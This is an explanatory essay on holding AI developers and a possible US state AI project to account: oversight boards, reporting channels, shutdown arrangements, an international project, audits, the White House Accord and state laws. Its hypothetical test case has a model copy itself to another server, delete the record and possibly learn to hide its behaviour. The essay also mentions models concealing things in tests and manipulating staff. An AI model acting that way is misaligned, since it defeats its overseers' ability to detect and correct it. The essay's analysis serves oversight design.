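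The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). No federal rule required the monitoring, so OpenAI was acting on its own reasons for safety. Those reasons were unusually strong just after the attack, and a better test will be whether OpenAI keeps the monitoring after a year without incidents.

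Both companies rewrote their frameworks as their models approached the thresholds those frameworks set. Anthropic loosened its promises, while OpenAI says it is tightening its safeguards. Outsiders can check OpenAI's claim only by comparing the old thresholds and required safeguards with the new ones.

### Do fixed rules soon become obsolete?

Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force told Curi that rigid AI legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. The companies' experience partly supports him. Anthropic expected clear thresholds in 2023 but had found a wide grey area by 2026. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

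But obsolescence explains few of the government's reversals. Trump revoked Biden's order before anyone could tell how well it worked, and the H20 rules changed during trade talks. The government can also revise outdated rules instead of reversing them, but if every revision needed the agreement of distant veto players, outdated details could survive for years. Congress could reduce that problem by putting the basic duty in a statute and letting an agency update the technical thresholds.

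Kupor's own alternative relies on a fixed rule. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of government oversight. American law has forbidden companies to mislead investors since the 1930s, and the ban has lasted because it states a general duty that doesn't depend on any particular technology. But the ban protects investors, so a company that honestly disclosed a danger and released the model anyway might not have broken it.

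## Ways to hold a project to its policy and its leaders to account

A rule restrains a leader only if somebody can tell when she has broken it and make her answer for it. This can be difficult in a large organisation. Suppose an engineer notices that a model concealed something during a test. Her manager shortens the finding to one line, a committee approves the release after reading his summary, and the chief executive signs. If the model then does serious harm, each of them has an excuse. The engineer reported the problem, the manager passed it on, the committee never saw the test, and the chief executive relied on the committee.

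The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued for judging each official by what she contributed and what she knew or should have known. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone for what she couldn't have known, and it excuses everyone below her. Blaming the whole organisation holds no individual responsible. Thompson also argued that an official remains responsible even if someone else would have done the same. AI companies come close to making that excuse when they argue that a careless rival would go ahead anyway.

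Hamilton's remedy was to give one person final authority. That makes clear whom to blame, but it changes that person's behaviour only if outsiders can see the decision and impose a consequence. Suppose a reckless release is worth 10 to an executive and carries a penalty of 50. If outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of finding out, and the same chance of acting once they know, her expected penalty is 12.5 and she holds back. If she can cut the chance of discovery to 20 per cent by classifying the records, her expected penalty falls to 5 and she goes ahead.

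### A design for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out in detail how a government project could create such records and give someone the power to act on them. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the US should have a single state project.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance, or whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set factor. Effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms. Some companies' safety frameworks have set testing thresholds at two, four and six times the previous level. The project would require a report well before a capability became intolerable, to leave time to respond.

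Urgent warnings would use a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to an imminent threat. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a civilian board of technical experts make the main safety decisions. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid training a large model and using it inside the project. She takes the method of appointment from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants but can only make recommendations. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

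A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test. Riskier steps, such as using a new model internally or restarting after a pause, would need a supermajority. The technical team would have to present a safety case at each of these steps.

The president or any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The data centre would have no outside connection for a remote shutdown, so they would have to act through one designated person at the site. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

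An internal audit team, perhaps under its own inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. It would not decide which risks to accept, because people who want to proceed may be tempted to underestimate the risk.

Staff who disagree with a safety decision could take it to a panel of three people outside their chain of command, as employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal if the case failed.

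### One dangerous test result

Suppose an engineer finds that the project's newest model has tried to copy itself to another server and delete the record. She tells the designated person, who stops the run. Within the hour, the audit and risk teams receive the reasons for stopping it, and an emergency message goes simultaneously to the board and the White House. If the teams find the threat credible, the board takes over within several hours.

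The developers propose a fix. The risk team estimates a 2 per cent chance of losing control of the model if the run continues, and the board's limit is 0.1 per cent. If resuming the run takes a supermajority of four votes out of five, any two members can keep it stopped. The engineer thinks the fix has only taught the model to hide its behaviour better, so she files a dissent, and the panel orders another test. Months later, an investigator could establish who knew about the result, when they knew and how they voted.

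A determined executive could defeat this process without openly breaking a rule, most easily by preventing the report. Hastings-Woodhouse lists changes to the reporting requirements among the decisions that need only a simple majority. The president's party could hold three of the five seats, so three loyal members could raise the threshold until a result like the engineer's no longer had to be reported. It would then be unlikely that anyone would have to stop the run, so the three members would be unlikely to need the fourth vote required to restart it. Weakening a reporting rule should therefore need a supermajority too.

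The executive could also replace the people who oversee a project. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason. The Supreme Court let him remove members of several other independent agencies that year while they challenged their dismissals. In January 2025 he had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons for the dismissals, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general.

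Another weakness is the proposal's division between safety and strategy. The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, while the president and his officials would decide how to use it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the line isn't sharp. An executive could present an unsafe deployment as an urgent military necessity and claim that the board had no say.

Finally, the president could order the designated person to restart the run despite the vote. The board could go to court, and Congress could cut off funding, but either might take months. In the meantime, the run would stay stopped only if the designated person obeyed the law rather than the president. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for responding to an internal power grab, possibly including an emergency shutdown, but her paper doesn't cover the wider problem of concentrated power. Her design is much better at catching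 honest mistakes than at restraining a leader who means to ignore the rules.

### The atomic oversight bodies

The early nuclear programme shows how an outside body with more political power can strengthen oversight. The 1946 law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission also created Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant volunteering information without being asked. The committee could also write legislation, which joint committees of Congress normally can't do. Its members saw secret material, and many served long enough to understand it.

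The committee's value became clear in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's expert advisers on reactor safety wrote that they did not have enough information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and refused to publish the advisers' letter. But one commissioner had mentioned the warning to Congress, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, made the dispute public. In 1957 Congress made the advisory group permanent by law and required its reports on new reactors to be public. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

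The advisers in this case resembled Hastings-Woodhouse's board but had no veto. Their warning didn't stop construction, but because Congress learned of it, the commission could no longer suppress the next one. The Joint Committee could enforce its wishes on the commission through new laws and budgets. It had much less power over the president, who decided whether to use the weapons.

The committee was a poor check on the programme's overall direction. Its leading members wanted more reactors, more weapons and a nuclear navy, and they often complained that the commission was too slow. Secrecy made this worse, because few outsiders knew enough to contradict them. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among several others. This suggests giving an AI project the same duty to inform Congress, but having it report to more than one committee, so that no single group of enthusiasts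 controls what Congress hears.

### One project or several

Rival projects can hold each other to account without any official role. Employees of one company can recognise a suspicious claim by another, and they have a commercial reason to expose it. Forethought counts the loss of this check among the drawbacks of merging the Western projects. Fewer people outside a single project would have the skill to discover, for example, that its models were secretly loyal to someone.

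One substitute Forethought considers is for a single project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, so that more people could see what the models do. Another is a law forbidding the project to buy political advertising, lobby or invest in the media. But Forethought asks what would make a very powerful project respect such limits, and says it has seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough.

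Rival companies can help expose a project's faults, but they can't order it to stop, and they may keep quiet about faults they share. Competition also pushes each company to move faster. Several projects under common rules would probably be easier to hold to account than one, provided that some public body could act on what the rivals exposed.

### A coalition of states

Other governments could also restrain a national leader. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a way to do this through a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The project's founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to build AGI and ban the training of frontier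 models anywhere else on their territory.

The US would own 52 per cent of the project and hold the same share of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI should aim for and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The first of these two requirements may be weaker than it looks. The plan puts 23 per cent of the shares on general sale, and companies may buy these shares but can't vote with them. If companies bought them all, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach two-thirds by itself. The only restraint on it would then be that six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four of its partners could block one.

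MacAskill proposes safeguards in addition to votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures would let the partners enforce the treaty against the US without waiting for a court. They may not be technically feasible, as he acknowledges for the encryption. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controlled an American data centre might be able to copy the weights then.

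Intelsat offers some encouragement, because the US began with about 61 per cent of it and later accepted a cap of 40 per cent on any member's votes. MacAskill's plan would also replace the first treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But by then a country that could run AGI alone might have little reason to give anything up. MacAskill tentatively favours the project but expects many of the details to be wrong. He also worries that it would be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

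### Openness and secrecy

All of these checks depend on what outsiders know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy makes losing control of AI more likely, because fewer experts can look for mistakes, and that it concentrates power in the few people who know what the AI can do.

The number of experts could matter a lot. If each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten working independently have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, and 100 will almost certainly find it. The gain would be smaller if they all made similar mistakes. Openness also helps with the second danger, since Congress, the courts and voters can't respond to a capability they haven't heard of.

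Secrecy has good uses too. Publishing a model's weights would give them to everyone, including hostile governments, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But a project could keep the weights and such details secret and still publish its models' capabilities, the argument that they are safe, and the rules about whom they obey. Cleared members of Congress and outside auditors could inspect the rest.

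Keeping the federal testing framework of August 2026 private is hard to defend on these grounds. Test questions may need to stay secret, but the duties of companies and officials don't. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies, and that smaller developers were unhappy that it stayed private. A developer that can't read the rules can't tell whether officials apply them equally to its larger rivals.

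### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The AI itself could act as a check inside the project. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them. Otherwise a leader could replace officials who might refuse with AI systems that would always obey. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could give such systems duties without rights, and that this matters most for AI working for the government.

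Refusing only unlawful orders is a narrower restriction than the limits Anthropic put in its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and a model that refused only unlawful orders would satisfy that demand. But people may disagree about what is lawful, and a president's lawyers may write an opinion that approves a disputed order. An AI that always accepts their opinion would hardly restrain him, but if it always relies on its own reading of the law, its developer's training decides questions that belong to judges. When an order calls for drastic and irreversible action, the AI could decline until a court or a second authority had confirmed the order.

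A leader could also hide an illegal operation from the AI by dividing it into thousands of small tasks, each of which looked innocent to the copy that received it. One copy might compile a list of addresses and another might schedule vehicles, neither knowing that the purpose was to arrest opponents. Separate systems that monitor large operations as a whole would help, as long as the leader didn't control them too.

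If a model refuses a project leader's order, the leader could retrain it to obey, so this protection is only as strong as the rules about who may change the model. At a minimum, more than one person should have to approve any change to whom the model obeys, and auditors should be able to compare the running model with the approved version. An engineer who refused to make such a change would still need legal protection.

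### What exists at the end of 2026

None of these designs is in force. The table shows the main existing ways to hold American AI projects to account, apart from company boards and the conditions specific to OpenAI.

| Mechanism | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody directly; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken promise as deception | The six companies that signed |
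| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general; covered employees who suffer retaliation | Developers of the most advanced models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Large developers of such models |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees who suffer retaliation; the state attorney general | Employers in any industry |
| Congressional oversight | Committees, with help from the courts | Companies, and with more difficulty the executive branch |

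### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unexpected hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

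These are sensible steps, but the accord is not a law and has no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it names no auditors and no agency to supervise the companies. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies compares the accord with the agreements her team used to write, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. She points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because they would make a breach impossible to prove.

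The full text is slightly firmer than that. In a later sentence, the companies declare that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might act against one that made this promise and hired no auditor. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible deception and risks to consumers. But vague promises are hard to enforce, and Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the accord leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined (Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*).

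At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. The board committees "will aim to" meet by the same day in January to review compliance. The new deadlines are progress, since anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But a committee that meets on the day the standards are due, a month after the auditor's appointment, will have little evidence to review.

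The choice of auditor matters as much as the date. Each company selects its own, and the accord sets no common method of testing (Kumari, *US AI accord*). A company might prefer an auditor who rarely finds anything serious. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

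Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so rechecking would be harder. But the six companies could copy the other two changes without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Even then, an auditor could only report, because the accord doesn't require a company to delay a model that fails its audit.

### State laws

State laws carry small penalties. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations due over the coming year average more than that every eight minutes. The reporting duties may matter more than the fines. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it threatens lives. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments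 of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which the federal government does not require.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state relies much on independent auditors. Both mainly require companies to publish their own rules and be truthful about whether they follow them, so a company with weak rules can comply easily.

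SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report dangers internally and tell them each month what it has done about their reports. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work might have to rely on general employment law.

Illinois has a broader whistleblower law, which protects employees in any industry who disclose, in good faith, what they believe to be a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse criticises the same phrase in the federal law for contractors, because an employee may have good reason to fear an AI model without being able to specify what it will do. She discusses a standard that would protect employees who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would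 protect more people who turn out to be wrong, but waiting for certainty may delay a warning until it is too late.

The federal government wants to remove some of these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, expects the effort to fail. Congress can override state laws, but attempts to do so through a budget bill and a defence bill failed that year. Even if these laws survive, the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government's own operations, so a state attorney general who can investigate OpenAI could do little about a federal project that had absorbed the company.

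### What the new Congress can do

Congress can oversee both companies and the executive branch. Democrats won control in November and will take over its committees on 3 January 2027. A law would need wide support, and the bill that would let the NSA block releases will lapse when the old Congress ends, so somebody would have to reintroduce it. Investigations need much less support, because a committee majority can usually demand documents and call witnesses without the agreement of the other party or the president.

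Congressional subpoenas work best against companies. If a company refuses a Senate subpoena, the Senate can ask a federal court to order it to comply, but the statute that allows this excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity. Either chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the prosecutor who would bring the case works for the president. A civil lawsuit to enforce a subpoena can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

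Congress has a stronger hold over a state project through its control of funding. It could refuse to pay for a large training run unless an independent board had approved it, or for a military AI system without protection against unlawful orders. A president could veto a spending bill with these conditions, but then he wouldn't get the money. This power is much weaker against companies that raise their own funds.

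Congressional committees could begin with factual questions. They could ask the six signatories who their auditors are and what those auditors are allowed to see, and keep pressing the Commerce Department on why its testing centre stopped publishing safety research. They could also request the text of the federal testing framework. Either chamber could set up a special committee on AI without the president's consent. But Congress would have to pass a statute, which Trump could veto, to give that committee the legal right the Joint Committee had to learn about problems before it knew to ask.
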